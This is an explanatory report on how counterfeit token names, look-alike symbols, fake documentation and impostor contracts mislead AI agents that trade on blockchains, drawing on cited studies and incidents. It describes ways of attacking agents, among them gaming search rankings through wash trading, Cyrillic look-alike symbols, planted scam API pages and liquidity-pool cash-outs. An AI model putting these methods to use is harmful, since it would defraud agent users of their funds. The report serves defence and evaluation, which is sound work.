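# Misleading token names, addresses and contract labels as a threat to AI agents that use blockchains

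## Why a name on a blockchain proves nothing about identity

A public blockchain is a record of who owns what. Many computers keep identical copies of it, and anyone may write to it. Some blockchains also run programs, and the best known of these is Ethereum, launched in 2015. People use it to hold and trade digital assets without a bank, and some now delegate that work to AI agents. These are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, including a cryptocurrency wallet. Agents rely largely on words to identify things, such as a token's name, a contract's label or a service's description. Anyone can attach those words to anything on a public blockchain, but money goes to whatever address the transaction contains. An agent told to buy a well-known token can therefore buy a worthless one with the same name, even if nobody has broken into its software or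 stolen its keys.

### Accounts, contracts and tokens

An Ethereum account has a balance and an address. The address is "0x" followed by forty hexadecimal digits, and it works roughly like a bank account number. A person controls an account through a private key, a long secret number that produces digital signatures. The network moves assets out of the account only with a valid signature. The Ethereum website's page *Ethereum accounts* explains that software creates the address by deriving a public key from the private one, hashing it (hashing turns any data into a short fingerprint) and keeping the last 20 bytes. A wallet is the application the owner uses to see the balance and sign transactions, while the assets themselves stay on the ledger.

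Some accounts have no key because a program called a smart contract controls them. The program is stored on the blockchain and can hold and move assets. Anyone can deploy one for a fee, and nobody can change its code afterwards. A contract's address is also calculated, usually from the deployer's address and a count of the deployer's earlier transactions. A newer method uses the deployer's address, a value the deployer picks and a hash of the code. With either method, a newcomer cannot choose an address that already belongs to someone else's contract.

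Names are not calculated in this way. Apart from Ethereum's own coin, ether (ETH), most assets on the chain are tokens, and a token is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and balances. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) sets out the functions that a token contract should offer so that wallets and exchanges can handle every token in the same way. The function "transfer" moves an amount to an address. With "approve", an owner lets another address withdraw the owner's tokens, in one or more withdrawals, up to a stated amount. This permission is called an approval, and the spender uses it by calling "transferFrom". These three functions identify accounts by address, and the only functions in the standard that return text are "name" and "symbol".

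Vogelsteller and Buterin marked the name and symbol functions as optional aids to usability, and told developers that other software must not expect the values to be present. ERC-20 does not require a name to be true or to differ from names already in use. In practice, the deployer types the name into the source code. *Tracking Counterfeit Cryptocurrency End-to-end* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the two lines that give HuobiToken its name and its symbol, HT, and anyone could paste them into a new contract. The researchers also searched for the dollar-pegged token Tether USD on Etherscan, a block explorer (a website for looking up what is on the chain), and found over 170 tokens with that name or its symbol, USDT. The wallet maker MetaMask tells its users in *Token safety practices* that anyone can create a token and call it what they like, so they should check the address.

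The token wARB shows that a deployer can fake balances as well as names. It imitates ARB, the governance token of the Arbitrum network, and the Ethereum website uses it as the example in *How to identify scam tokens*. By convention, a "w" marks a wrapped asset, an ERC-20 stand-in for something that is not itself an ERC-20 token. ARB is already an ERC-20 token, so it does not need wrapping. About 16% of all wARB appears to belong to the address that deployed the real ARB. That address is genuine, but the balance is recorded only in wARB's own contract, where wARB's deployer could set it to anything. The deployer could not give wARB the same contract address as ARB.

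Identifying a token requires both its contract address and the chain that the contract is on. The same address can belong to different contracts on two chains, because the usual method of computing a contract address doesn't depend on the contract's code. Since many blockchains use Ethereum's address format, a transaction includes a chain ID as well as a destination, as shown in the documentation of ethers, a JavaScript library for Ethereum.

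### From a sentence to a signed transaction

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by what they accept from a user: a question, an instruction or a goal. Its example of an instruction is "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap". USDC is a token that the company Circle issues and redeems for dollars. Uniswap is an exchange that runs on smart contracts, without brokers. Investors deposit pairs of tokens in a shared liquidity pool, and other people pay them a small fee to swap one token for the other. Uniswap sets no conditions for listing, so anyone can open a pool for any token.

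An agent that carries out the instruction goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the sentence and picks out an amount and three names. ETH is the chain's own coin and needs no lookup. USDC and Uniswap do.
2. It looks for the address behind each name. Its material is mostly text: a list of tokens, a search result, a page on a block explorer, the symbol that a contract returns. Strangers may have written any of it.
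3. It builds the transaction. The "to" field gets the address of Uniswap's router, the contract that arranges trades. The data field gets a route, which is a list of token addresses, and also the least amount the buyer will accept, a recipient and a deadline. The value field gets 1 ETH.
4. A person or an automated rule looks the transaction over. Wallets often translate addresses back into names at this point, so text returns, but only on the screen.
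5. The wallet signs with the private key and sends the transaction to the network, whose computers execute it.

Names can affect where money goes until the agent fills in the addresses. After that, a name may still persuade somebody to approve the transaction, but it doesn't change what the transaction does. The Ethereum website's page *Transactions* breaks down a simple token transfer, in which the data field holds only three things: four bytes that identify the function, "transfer"; 32 bytes for the recipient's address; and 32 bytes for the amount, 990,206,452 of the token's smallest units. Only the contract address in the "to" field identifies the token. The function's name appears only as those four bytes, which are part of a hash and which several known functions share.

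*Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this translation using 300 days of real Ethereum transactions, and its scoring reflects the same fact. A model has to return the contract's name and address, the function, the parameters and the amount of ETH. The name is there for human readers. Under the strictest measure, an answer must have the right address but can still pass with the wrong contract name if everything else is right.

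The minimum amount in the data field does not establish a token's identity either. One of Pan and colleagues' examples is an exchange of 1 ETH for at least 2,500 USDC. Such a minimum protects only the number of tokens received, and a counterfeiter can create 2,500 units of a worthless token for almost nothing.

Selling a token usually takes an extra transaction. To swap 1,000 USDC for ETH, the agent first calls "approve" on the USDC contract so that Uniswap's contract may withdraw it, and then requests the swap. Approving the wrong address can be worse than a bad purchase, which loses no more than the price paid. If the approved address belongs to a thief, the thief has a standing permission to take valuable tokens.

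### Why a mistake usually stands

Ethereum gives no warning when a transaction uses the wrong address. It cancels a transaction when the code it calls fails, but a swap into a counterfeit token can succeed. The network treats the swap as a valid trade because the pool exists, the contract runs as its author wrote it, and the buyer receives the promised number of units.

A bank can sometimes recall a misdirected payment because banks control the accounts at both ends. A wallet provider does not hold the user's funds, and the Ethereum website's introduction to wallets, *Holding the keys to your digital future*, warns beginners that there is no customer support and no way to reverse a transaction. The network finalizes a block some time after adding it. According to *Transactions*, changing a finalized block would take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars.

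A blockchain transfer is usually final, but the recipient can send the money back, and the issuers of some tokens, such as USDC, can freeze a thief's balance. In 2016 the Ethereum community changed the chain's rules to recover what an attacker had taken from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, but it won't do that for one buyer who got the wrong token. A mistaken approval is easier to fix, because a new call to "approve" for the same spender overwrites the old one. Setting the amount to zero ends the permission, though this only helps if the spender hasn't already used it.

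### What changes when an agent does the reading

In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, Algithami (2026) warns that an attacker can steer an agent towards a harmful transaction through misleading metadata, the descriptive text attached to a token, contract or tool. One example is a token name collision, in which two or more tokens share a name or symbol but have different contract addresses. The other is a phishing contract, which poses as a legitimate service and takes the caller's assets. Algithami says both work because agents tend to trust identifiers that look plausible. The claim is a single clause in a threat model, with no experiment to show how often agents fall for these attacks.

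The clause belongs to one of five levels of authority that an agent may have:

| Level in Algithami's survey | What the agent may do | What stands between a wrong address and a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analytics | Answer questions about the chain | A person, who would have to make the trade by hand |
| Intent generation | Propose a transaction | A person, who reads a preview and signs or refuses |
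| Delegated execution | Transact within set limits | Limits on contracts, functions, amounts and time, in the account's own code |
| Autonomous signing | Build, sign and submit alone | Automated checks in front of the signing service |
| Multi-agent workflows | Share the work among several agents | A quorum of agents that check each proposal |

Algithami places misleading metadata at the level of intent generation, where the agent writes down the desired outcome in structured form, tests the transaction on a copy of the chain and shows the person a preview. Algithami proposes the Transaction Intent Schema as a common format for the desired outcome. The person makes the final check that the contracts and assets are correct. Algithami concedes that this check is weak when the preview is long or technical, or when the market is moving fast.

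A false name further weakens human approval, because the person reads names too. Wallets increasingly turn raw data into a sentence such as "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" before asking for a signature. This is better than signing unreadable code, but the sentence is only as reliable as the source of the word "USDC". If the wallet takes that word from the counterfeit contract, the person sees the same false name that misled the agent. Many users would have little other information to judge by. Romandini and colleagues describe agents that hide all the technical detail from people who may know nothing about blockchains.

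A person may still remember the right address or balk at an odd price. Algithami calls autonomous signing the most dangerous arrangement for a single agent because it removes this traditional last line of defence, and losses can follow at machine speed. The risk of delegated execution falls in between. A spending limit of 100 USDC a day caps the daily loss at that amount. A rule that permits only Uniswap's router protects less than it seems to, because the router also trades counterfeit tokens, and the token's address is in the transaction's parameters, which the rule doesn't check.

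### False facts, commands and plain errors

A misleading identifier gives the agent a false fact, so the agent does what its user asked but with the wrong token or contract. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, to make the model obey them instead of its user. Algithami puts injection in one class of attack and misleading metadata in another, together with false claims that a contract has passed an audit. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an agent to withstand six categories of attack, and they also list misinformation separately from indirect prompt injection.

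Spotlighting, one of the methods Wang and colleagues use for comparison, places markers around a tool's output to label it as untrusted. This is a sensible defence against hidden commands, since the model should treat the text as data and not obey it. But a false token symbol is already data, so an agent can treat it exactly as the defence intends and still buy the wrong token. Detecting the deception requires an independent source for the token's address.

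After a bad purchase, it can be hard to tell whether a false name misled the agent or an injected command directed it. A token's name is free text, so a deployer can put either one there. Algithami lists a transaction involving a look-alike token as one possible result of injection, so the same purchase can have either cause.

AI agents can make mistakes without being deceived. Pan and colleagues tested 16 language models and found that well-formed transactions often failed to bring about the intended change when executed on a copy of the chain, although nobody had planted anything to mislead the models. Tokens can also share a name for innocent reasons. HEDG, for example, moved to a new contract to gain new features, and Gao and colleagues did not count such migrated tokens as counterfeits. If an agent picked the abandoned HEDG contract by mistake, comparing the address with a trusted record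 would catch the error, just as it would catch a counterfeit. That check would not have helped the owner of the AI trading bot in Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), because the bot got the amount wrong, sending $250,000 instead of a small tip.

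## How an agent turns a name into an address

Name resolution turns a name such as "USDC" into one contract address on one chain. No register does this for every token, so agents commonly use six kinds of source, which differ most in who can write to them.

| Source | What goes in | What comes back | Who can write to it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | A name in the prompt | An address the model recalls or makes up | Anyone whose pages are in the training data | Invented, outdated or fraudulent addresses |
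| A supplied address book | A name | One address, or nothing | Whoever maintains the book | Missing or outdated entries |
| A token-search service | A name, symbol or address | A ranked list of tokens, often with age, pool size and trading volume | Anyone who deploys a token | An impostor comes first |
| A block explorer | A name or address | Pages about contracts, with their code and transactions | Deployers choose the token names; the explorer's staff add labels | The agent takes a deployer's text for the explorer's own |
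| Web search | A question | Web pages and social media posts | Anyone | Old, promotional or false pages |
| Project documentation | The site's web address | The project's list of its contracts | The project, or an impostor with a copy of the site | A fake site, or the right list for the wrong chain |

An agent may use several of these methods in a row. It might search the web for a project's site, copy an address from the site's documentation and look that address up on a block explorer. If the site is fake, the explorer will show an accurate page about the wrong contract, so the lookup will not reveal the problem.

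### Addresses from memory

The quickest method is for the model to recall an address from its training data. This can work for old and famous contracts. But the digits of an address look random, so a model that recalls only some of them can't work out the rest, and a token launched after training isn't in the data at all. Pan and colleagues describe a small model, Ministral 14B, that planned the right sequence of calls but lacked the contracts' addresses, so it filled in the null address, which is all zeros. That error is easy to catch, but a thief's address is harder to spot because it looks like any other.

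In November 2024 a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 to a false web address rather than a false contract address. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the conversation. The user asked for a script to buy a token on the Solana blockchain, supplied the token's contract address, and then required the purchase to go through pump.fun, a popular trading platform. Pump.fun had no official trading API (an interface through which programs use a service), and ChatGPT wrote code that called a fraudulent one and sent it the wallet's private key. The user got the script working after several rounds of debugging, and the thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes. They had spread documentation for their API across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, where both developers and the companies that collect training data would come across it.

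Chen and colleagues then tested whether this was a rare accident. They found 28,570 pages that were still accessible from two public databases of scam sites with about 307,000 entries in total. Language models read these pages and wrote ordinary programming requests that the pages might help with. Separate instances of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote the code without searching the web, and three scam detectors checked every web address in it. Across more than 265,000 requests, 4.24% of the programs contained at least one web address that a detector flagged.

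Every request came from a scam page, so this is not the rate for everyday programming. The team also collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 12.9%, and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 had the highest, 47.3%. Chen and colleagues present these as stress test results because they chose the requests for their difficulty. Gemini's rate was low in large part because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the programs it did write, 22.3% contained a malicious address, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5.

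The rates combine two errors: directing users to a fraudulent service they specified, and giving them an impostor's address for a legitimate service. About a quarter of the 1,377 requests contain a scam's web address or domain. Others name the fraudulent service without its address. One example, which Chen and colleagues showed at the ICML conference, asks for a script to trade through a particular fake exchange. A model that returns that exchange's address has resolved the name correctly, and the danger is the exchange itself. The pump.fun user named a legitimate service and received an impostor's address. The published figures do not show how often models make this second error.

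Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check the safety of every web address in its code. This lowered its rate of malicious code on the stress test from 50.0% to 29.4%, which is still too high.

### Addresses from a supplied book

A model with an address book doesn't have to recall addresses from memory. Pan and colleagues gave one to every model they tested in Intent2Tx, their April 2026 benchmark. It lists 16 tokens, including USDC, and the main contracts of well-known exchanges, lending services and bridges. They wanted to measure whether a model understands an instruction and can compose the transaction, and they explain that without the book, models, especially smaller ones, would lose marks for misremembering or inventing addresses. The design is reasonable, but it removes much of the step at which a model could mistake an impostor token or contract for the real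 one.

The instructions further reduce the model's need to look up addresses. Pan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write them from real transactions and allowed it to include a contract's address when the contract was obscure. One instruction, for at least 153.71 million units of a token, identifies the token only by address. Other instructions name tokens that aren't in the address book, so the model has to find their addresses. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct addresses for two such tokens, SPELL and Bounce. It may have remembered them or copied them from worked examples in its prompt.

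In one version of the test, each model also received three similar transactions with their answers. These examples raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the strictest measure for single transactions from 1% to 41%. The selection favoured examples that used the same contract and function, so some probably contained the address the model needed.

A model that picks the wrong token in Intent2Tx will normally fail, since the simulation compares the changes in token balances. But the results don't separate wrong tokens from wrong amounts or wrong functions. The models had no search tool and no impostor tokens to choose from, so Intent2Tx doesn't test whether a model can choose between two contracts with the same name.

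Sixteen tokens are a tiny share of those on Ethereum, and even the longer public token lists omit most tokens. When a user asks for a token that isn't in the address book, the agent has to search for its address.

### Searching for a token called ABC

Suppose a user tells an agent to spend $500 on "ABC", and a token-search service returns three results. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Genuine token | Impostor | Bridged version |
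|---|---|---|---|
| Name | ABC Protocol | ABC | ABC (bridged) |
| Symbol | ABC | ABC | ABC |
| Chain | Ethereum | Ethereum | A second network |
| Age | 3 years | 1 day | 1 year |
| Value of assets in the pool | $40 million | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Trading volume, last 24 hours | $6 million | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| Price | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The impostor's deployer set its price to match the genuine token's. In a simple liquidity pool, the ratio between the two assets determines the price, so putting in 10,000 impostor tokens and $20,000 worth of ETH priced each token at $2. Half of the pool's stated value is therefore tokens that cost almost nothing to create.

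If the service ranks results by text match, the impostor can come first. All three symbols match the request exactly, so the service may use the names to break the tie, and "ABC" is a closer match than "ABC Protocol". A counterfeiter can check the genuine token's name and choose one that better matches likely searches. This costs no more than the fee for deploying a contract.

An agent can also get the impostor if the list puts the newest token first. That order suits traders looking for new launches, but an agent looking for an established token will get the most recently deployed one instead. If a newer token pushes the impostor down the list, the impostor's deployer can launch it again.

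Ranking by trading volume puts the genuine token first, with $6 million against the impostor's $3,000. An attacker can reverse this ranking by wash trading, which means trading with itself. At a typical pool fee of 0.3%, $6.5 million of wash trades would incur $19,500 in fees, but these go to whoever supplied the pool's liquidity, which in the impostor's pool is the attacker. The attacker's main cost is therefore the network's transaction fees, which can be low.

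Pool size is harder to fake. To match the genuine pool, the attacker would need to put in about $20 million of ETH alongside the impostor tokens. The attacker could withdraw the ETH later, but would have to own or borrow it first. None of these differences help an agent that picks the first result if the service sells promoted places at the top.

Once the agent has chosen the impostor, the price quote gives little warning. With a 0.3% fee, a pool that holds *x* dollars' worth of ETH and *y* tokens pays out the following number of tokens for an order of *d* dollars:

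tokens received = 0.997*d* × *y* / (*x* + 0.997*d*)

For $500, the impostor's pool returns about 243 tokens and the genuine pool about 249. If the agent requires at least 240, either purchase will succeed. If it buys from the impostor's pool, the user's wallet will show a balance of about 243 ABC.

An agent that reads all the columns has good reason to suspect the impostor, because it is one day old and its pool is a thousandth the size of the genuine token's. The agent can't make this comparison if its search tool returns only the top result, or only symbols and addresses.

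The bridged version poses a different problem because it is legitimate. A bridge locks up tokens on one chain and issues stand-ins for them on another. The stand-in has its own contract, and its value depends on the bridge's ability to return the original. If the user's money is on the second chain, the bridged version may be what the user wants, but ranking by volume or pool size would still select the token on Ethereum. The right choice depends on what the user meant, which no ranking can determine. The agent should check which chain the user's money is on and ask the user if the choice is still unclear.

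### Whether newer benchmarks count a wrong token as an error

*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) covers requests for trades and other operations in decentralized finance (DeFi), or financial services that run on smart contracts. It classifies a completed trade as unsafe if its price impact, the loss a buyer suffers because the order is large for the pool, exceeds 5%. The $500 purchase of the impostor has a price impact of about 2.7%, counting the pool fee, so it would pass.

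The benchmark's other checks would not catch it either. They require a concrete value in every necessary field but, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, don't compare that value with the request. The simulated trades use mock tokens, so there is no genuine contract to miss. The main finding is that ordinary prompting led to 14 to 19 unsafe trades for each combination of model and prompt, but this concerns the size of orders, not the identity of tokens.

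An NFT (non-fungible token) represents a unique item. For its 510 tasks with NFTs, *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a local copy of a blockchain to replay everything the agent did, so an agent that transfers the wrong item fails.

But every task also supplies the addresses of the contracts involved and of the people mentioned in the instructions, so the agent never has to find the right collection among several with the same name. One group of 13 tasks covers "control, identity and custody checks", but none of the listed groups is about copied names.

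NFTBench tests whether an agent knows when to ask a question, as it may need to with the bridged version of ABC. Under its guidelines, an agent should ask when several tokens, accounts or wallets fit the instruction equally well. Of the 15 models tested in November 2026, ten passed at most three of the ten synthetic tasks that called for a question. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed eight. These tasks also cover other open decisions, such as whether to override somebody's rental, so the scores don't measure only the choice between similar names.

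### Web search and project documentation

A project's documentation is often the best place to find its contract addresses, but the agent must first find the genuine site, which means resolving another name, usually through web search. Impostors can publish documentation too, as the pump.fun thieves showed. An agent can also get the wrong address from genuine documentation, by copying the one for another network or reading a page written before the project moved to a new contract.

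CAIA, a benchmark from October 2025, offers some evidence of how much agents rely on web search. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 178 cryptocurrency research questions, on subjects such as fund movements and token design. The models had 23 tools, including web search, market data and blockchain analysis services. Of their 23,463 tool calls, 55.5% were Google and Twitter searches and 35.6% were to specialized blockchain tools.

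The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.4% of the questions correctly with tools and 27.5% without them. Junior analysts averaged 80%, but the comparison is rough because they were 16 people from university blockchain clubs and young companies, and they answered only a tenth of the questions. No newer CAIA scores appear to be available, and the models tested are now more than a year old, so current agents may well do better.

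All 17 models failed when asked how many tokens people had launched on pump.fun in a given month, though a single call to the data service DefiLlama would have answered the question. They searched the web and found outdated blog posts, refined the search and found speculation on social media, and then put together a wrong answer. None of them tried DefiLlama or any other blockchain tool.

Dai and colleagues conclude that models are misled by manipulated information because they use search instead of authoritative data. The tool counts support only part of this, since they show that models searched often, but not how many wrong answers came from false pages or how often a better tool was available for the same step. CAIA also tests research rather than purchases, so the models had no money to spend and a wrong answer didn't send anything to a wrong address.

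Using blockchain data would not have solved the naming problem. Dai and colleagues call this data verifiable ground truth, which is fair for balances and past transactions. They also report that direct queries, such as a request for a token's details, stayed accurate when models used no other tool. But such a query normally starts from an address. If the agent supplies the address of an impostor token that uses the symbol ABC, the query will accurately return ABC.

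### Losses involving live agents

The best-known loss by a live agent is the oversized tip mentioned earlier, where the mistake was in the amount, not the name. A bot called Lobstar Wilde sent the tip to a stranger on X on February 22, 2026. Its developer, pashpashpash, explains what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The bot bought roughly $300 worth of the Lobstar token to give away, then checked its balance and found 52 million tokens.

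Nearly all of the bot's tokens were a gift from the token's creator, but the bot had forgotten the gift when its session restarted. According to SolanaFloor, a news site, it mistook the whole balance for its new purchase and sent everything. Estimates of the loss range from the bot's own figure of about $250,000, which Finder reported, to the developer's $450,000.

The pump.fun case is closer to a naming error, because a request that named a legitimate service led to a fraudulent one. But a person ran that script, and ChatGPT did not control the wallet. In neither case did an agent choose the wrong token or payee by name and then pay on its own. How often that happens is unknown, and it would be hard to count from public records. The blockchain would show a valid purchase of a token called ABC, and only someone who knew which ABC the user wanted could tell that the agent had bought the wrong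 one.

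## Tokens that copy another token's name or symbol

The counterfeit token in the ABC example used an exact copy of another token's symbol. Other counterfeits add a word to a famous name or change a single character, and some legitimate tokens share a symbol by accident. A language model can learn more from the text in some of these cases than in others.

### Kinds of name collision

| Kind | Example | What the text reveals to a language model |
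|---|---|---|
| Identical name or symbol | A second "Tether USD" with the symbol USDT | Nothing, because the words match the genuine token's |
| Known name with an added word | USDT New | An extra word that suggests an update |
| Near-identical spelling | USDTT, or D4I for DAI | A different string that resembles a typing error |
| Look-alike characters | USDC with a Cyrillic letter in place of the C | A different string that looks the same on a screen |
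| Name that contradicts the symbol | "Official Useless Coin" with the symbol ETH | A mismatch, if the tool returns both fields |
| Honest collision | Hedgie and Hedge, both HDG | Two legitimate tokens, with no sign of which one the user meant |

An added word in a token's name can mislead a model that knows a lot about cryptocurrency. Gao and colleagues point out that people take a name like "USDT New" for a new version of the official token or another product from the same team. A model could make the same mistake, since projects sometimes move to new contracts. Added letters can also be genuine, like the W in WETH, a wrapped version of ether.

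Look-alike characters work because computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter C is U+0043 in the Unicode standard and the Cyrillic letter Es is U+0421, but most fonts draw them the same way. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a symbol that looks identical to USDC but has Cyrillic characters in place of the S and the C. A program that looks for an exact match in an address book will reject this symbol. Some software converts look-alikes to ordinary letters before comparing them. This helps a program detect counterfeits, but in a token search it would make the counterfeit match the real symbol exactly.

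Software splits text into fragments and passes each one to a language model as a number, so the model doesn't see the shapes of the letters. A USDC symbol containing Cyrillic letters will normally produce different fragments from the ordinary one, but the model may still read it as USDC, much as it reads past a typing error. An agent that works from screenshots gets less information, because the two symbols can be identical as images. Dau and colleagues did not test how often models detect the substitution.

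Some tokens on Solana, where creating a token is quick and cheap, have names that contradict their symbols. In *From Hype to Collapse*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found tokens there with the symbol ETH and names such as "ElonMuskTrumpHarris69Inu". They explain that many exchanges and wallets give priority to the symbol, so a buyer may never look at the name. An agent that gets both fields can spot the contradiction, but it shouldn't treat every odd pair as a fraud. One of the 100 large, genuine tokens in Gao and colleagues' study is called Chimpion and has the symbol BNANA.

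Tokens can share a name or symbol without any intent to deceive. Besides bridged versions and abandoned contracts, Gao and colleagues mention test tokens, which some issuers deploy under the intended name before the real launch. Symbols are also short, often three to five characters, so unrelated projects pick the same ones. Hedgie and Hedge both chose HDG, which resembles HEDG, the symbol of a third unrelated token.

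Scammers can also counterfeit a token that doesn't exist. After Facebook announced its Libra currency, scammers sold unrelated "Libra tokens". *Trade or Trick?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Teller Finance, a lending service that had not yet launched, warned on Twitter on August 19, 2020 that someone had created a fake Teller token and a Uniswap pool for it. An agent that searches for such a token may find only the counterfeit, so it can't detect the fake by noticing two tokens with the same name.

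### Counting the counterfeits

Gao and colleagues made the first large measurement of counterfeit tokens. They searched more than 176,000 ERC-20 tokens created up to March 18, 2020 for the names and symbols of the 100 Ethereum tokens with the highest market value. They classed a counterfeit as Type-1 if it had exactly the same name or symbol as the official token, and as Type-2 if it combined the official name with other characters or words.

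A text search also finds legitimate tokens, so the researchers removed three groups by hand: official tokens that had moved to a new address, test tokens from trustworthy creators, and independent projects with similar names. A token counted as an independent project if it had active transactions and legitimate information online. This rule probably misclassifies some tokens, since a fraudster can build a convincing website and a legitimate project may have too little activity to qualify.

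The search left 2,117 counterfeits, which imitated 94 of the 100 tokens. HuobiToken, issued by the exchange Huobi, had the most imitations, with 545, followed by Tether USD with 171. Exact copying was more common in symbols than in names:

| What the counterfeit copied exactly | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name and symbol | 499 | 23.6% |
| Symbol only | 961 | 45.4% |
| Name only | 214 | 10.1% |
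| Neither, but both were variations on the original | 443 | 20.9% |

An agent that matched symbols exactly would therefore have accepted 69% of these counterfeits, and one that matched names exactly would have accepted 34%. An agent that required both to match would still have accepted 24%, and it would have needed other information to tell those 499 tokens from the originals.

More than a quarter of the counterfeits were never transferred, and over 70% were active for less than a week. But scams involving 565 of them took at least $17 million (valued at the July 2020 price of ether) from 7,104 victims.

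Almost all of that money went to what Gao and colleagues call arbitrage scams, in which scammers used the counterfeit as a false payment. In a typical case, a group on the messaging service Telegram posed as an official Huobi channel and offered HuobiTokens at a bargain rate. The victim sent ether to an address posted in the group and received counterfeit HuobiTokens, or nothing. Some scammers sent genuine tokens the first time to win trust. One victim paid 1 ETH and received 55 real HuobiTokens, then sent another 115 ETH an hour later and received only counterfeits.

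The $17 million is therefore a poor measure of how much people lose by picking the wrong token from a list. The closest case in the data is the airdrop scam, which took about $227,000 from 2,037 people. Victims sent ether straight to a counterfeit's contract and automatically got counterfeit tokens in return. The arbitrage scams point to a different risk for agents that sell things or trade directly with strangers. Such an agent will accept a counterfeit if it confirms a payment by checking that "HT" has arrived.

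Dau and colleagues later examined Ethereum data from November 2022 to May 2025 and counted 55,064 fake tokens that imitate the top 100 tokens. They compiled the list to study scams in which fake tokens help forge transfer records. The most frequent targets were USDT (13,196 imitations), PEPE (7,452), USDC (6,106) and DAI (4,645).

Their program counts a token as fake if it has the same symbol as a top-100 token but a different address. Before comparing symbols, it undoes three common disguises: extra characters, numbers in place of letters, and look-alike letters from other alphabets. It also counts a token as fake if adding, removing or replacing one character would make its symbol match a genuine one, but only if the contract is also suspicious. A contract is suspicious if nobody has published matching source code for it on Etherscan, or if it lets an account with no tokens send some anyway.

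The extra condition is necessary because genuine symbols are often one edit apart. USDC and USDT differ by a single letter, and replacing one letter of DAI with another gives 75 possible symbols. To limit mistakes further, Dau and colleagues began with a list of the 600 largest tokens, since a symbol that resembles one in the top 100 may be more closely related to a smaller token.

The rule for identical symbols has no such safeguard, so it probably counts some honest tokens as fakes, which could include old versions, tests and unrelated projects. PEPE is a likely source of errors because Pepe is a cartoon frog that was famous online long before the token existed, and people may have named joke tokens after the frog without pretending to be the established one. The rule also misses some counterfeits because it compares only symbols, so it would not have caught the 214 tokens in Gao and colleagues'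 data that copied only the name.

The two teams studied different periods and different sets of popular tokens, and only Gao and colleagues removed honest matches by hand, so the rise from 2,117 to 55,064 is not a growth rate. *Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) used a looser rule and found even more matches. It compared all token contracts deployed between January and November 2024 with the token lists of well-known exchanges, and found 210,307 whose names were identical to those of widely traded tokens but whose addresses were not on the lists. The paper treats all of these as potentially malicious, though some must be honest matches. An agent that searches by name has to deal with all of these tokens, however many are fraudulent.

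Chen and colleagues examined 100,063 tokens that appeared on three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025 and labelled 76,469 of them as rug pulls, schemes in which the creators attract buyers, take their money and abandon the token. They then looked at the tokens' names and symbols, and found 3,203 with a symbol that resembled a major asset or popular concept and a name that had no clear connection to it. Another 1,030 had names that closely resembled a well-known token or brand, such as "USDTea", which used the symbol USDT, and "Official TIKTOK COIN".

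Together these make up at most 5.5% of the rug pulls. Many of the others used a fashionable theme, and words like "AI", "agent" and "trump" were especially common. An agent that recognised every imitation of a known name would still face most of the fraudulent tokens on these exchanges. It would encounter them mainly when looking for new tokens to buy, not when following an instruction to buy USDC.

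### Wallets that list tokens with the same name

Some wallets give people the same ambiguous choice that a search tool gives an agent. Hu and colleagues built a program that operates browser wallets, reads the screen with text recognition and looks for misleading displays. They ran it on 39 popular browser extensions, including 34 wallets and five security checkers.

When the program searched for a token by name, some of the wallets showed a drop-down box with several tokens of the same name. TokenPocket was the worst because it allowed searches only by name and returned names without addresses. If it had listed three entries called "Tether USD", neither a user nor an agent operating the wallet through its screen could have told them apart.

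Seven of the 39 extensions had problems with token details, but this figure also covers a different fault, in which wallets let users overwrite details such as the number of decimal places and then show only the edited version. A scammer could persuade a user to make an edit that makes a large balance look small, and then to send the tokens away. Hu and colleagues reported the problems to the developers, and at least one wallet, Phantom, had fixed its problem by the time they published. The others may have changed since.

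### How a counterfeit earns money

A counterfeiter can make money from an ordinary liquidity pool on an exchange such as Uniswap. In return for the 10,000 tokens and $20,000 worth of ETH, the deployer of the impostor ABC received liquidity tokens, which are a claim on the pool's contents. According to Xia and colleagues, someone who returns a given fraction of all the liquidity tokens receives the same fraction of each asset in the pool. As the only depositor, the deployer holds all the liquidity tokens and can therefore take everything in the pool.

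Now suppose that 20 agents make the same mistake and each spend $500 on the impostor. The first receives about 243 tokens. Each purchase adds ETH to the pool and removes tokens, which raises the price, so the twentieth agent receives only about 113. The results are as follows:

| | At the start | After 20 purchases | After the deployer withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH in the pool | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
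| Impostor tokens in the pool | 10,000 | 6,675 | 0 |
| Impostor tokens held by the agents | 0 | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| Price per token | $2.00 | $4.49 | No market |

If the price of ETH stays the same, the deployer gets back $10,000 more than the original deposit, minus network fees. The agents' token balances haven't changed, but nobody will exchange the tokens for anything. Until the withdrawal, the rising price makes the impostor look like a good investment, but it also makes the impostor easier to spot, since genuine ABC still costs $2.

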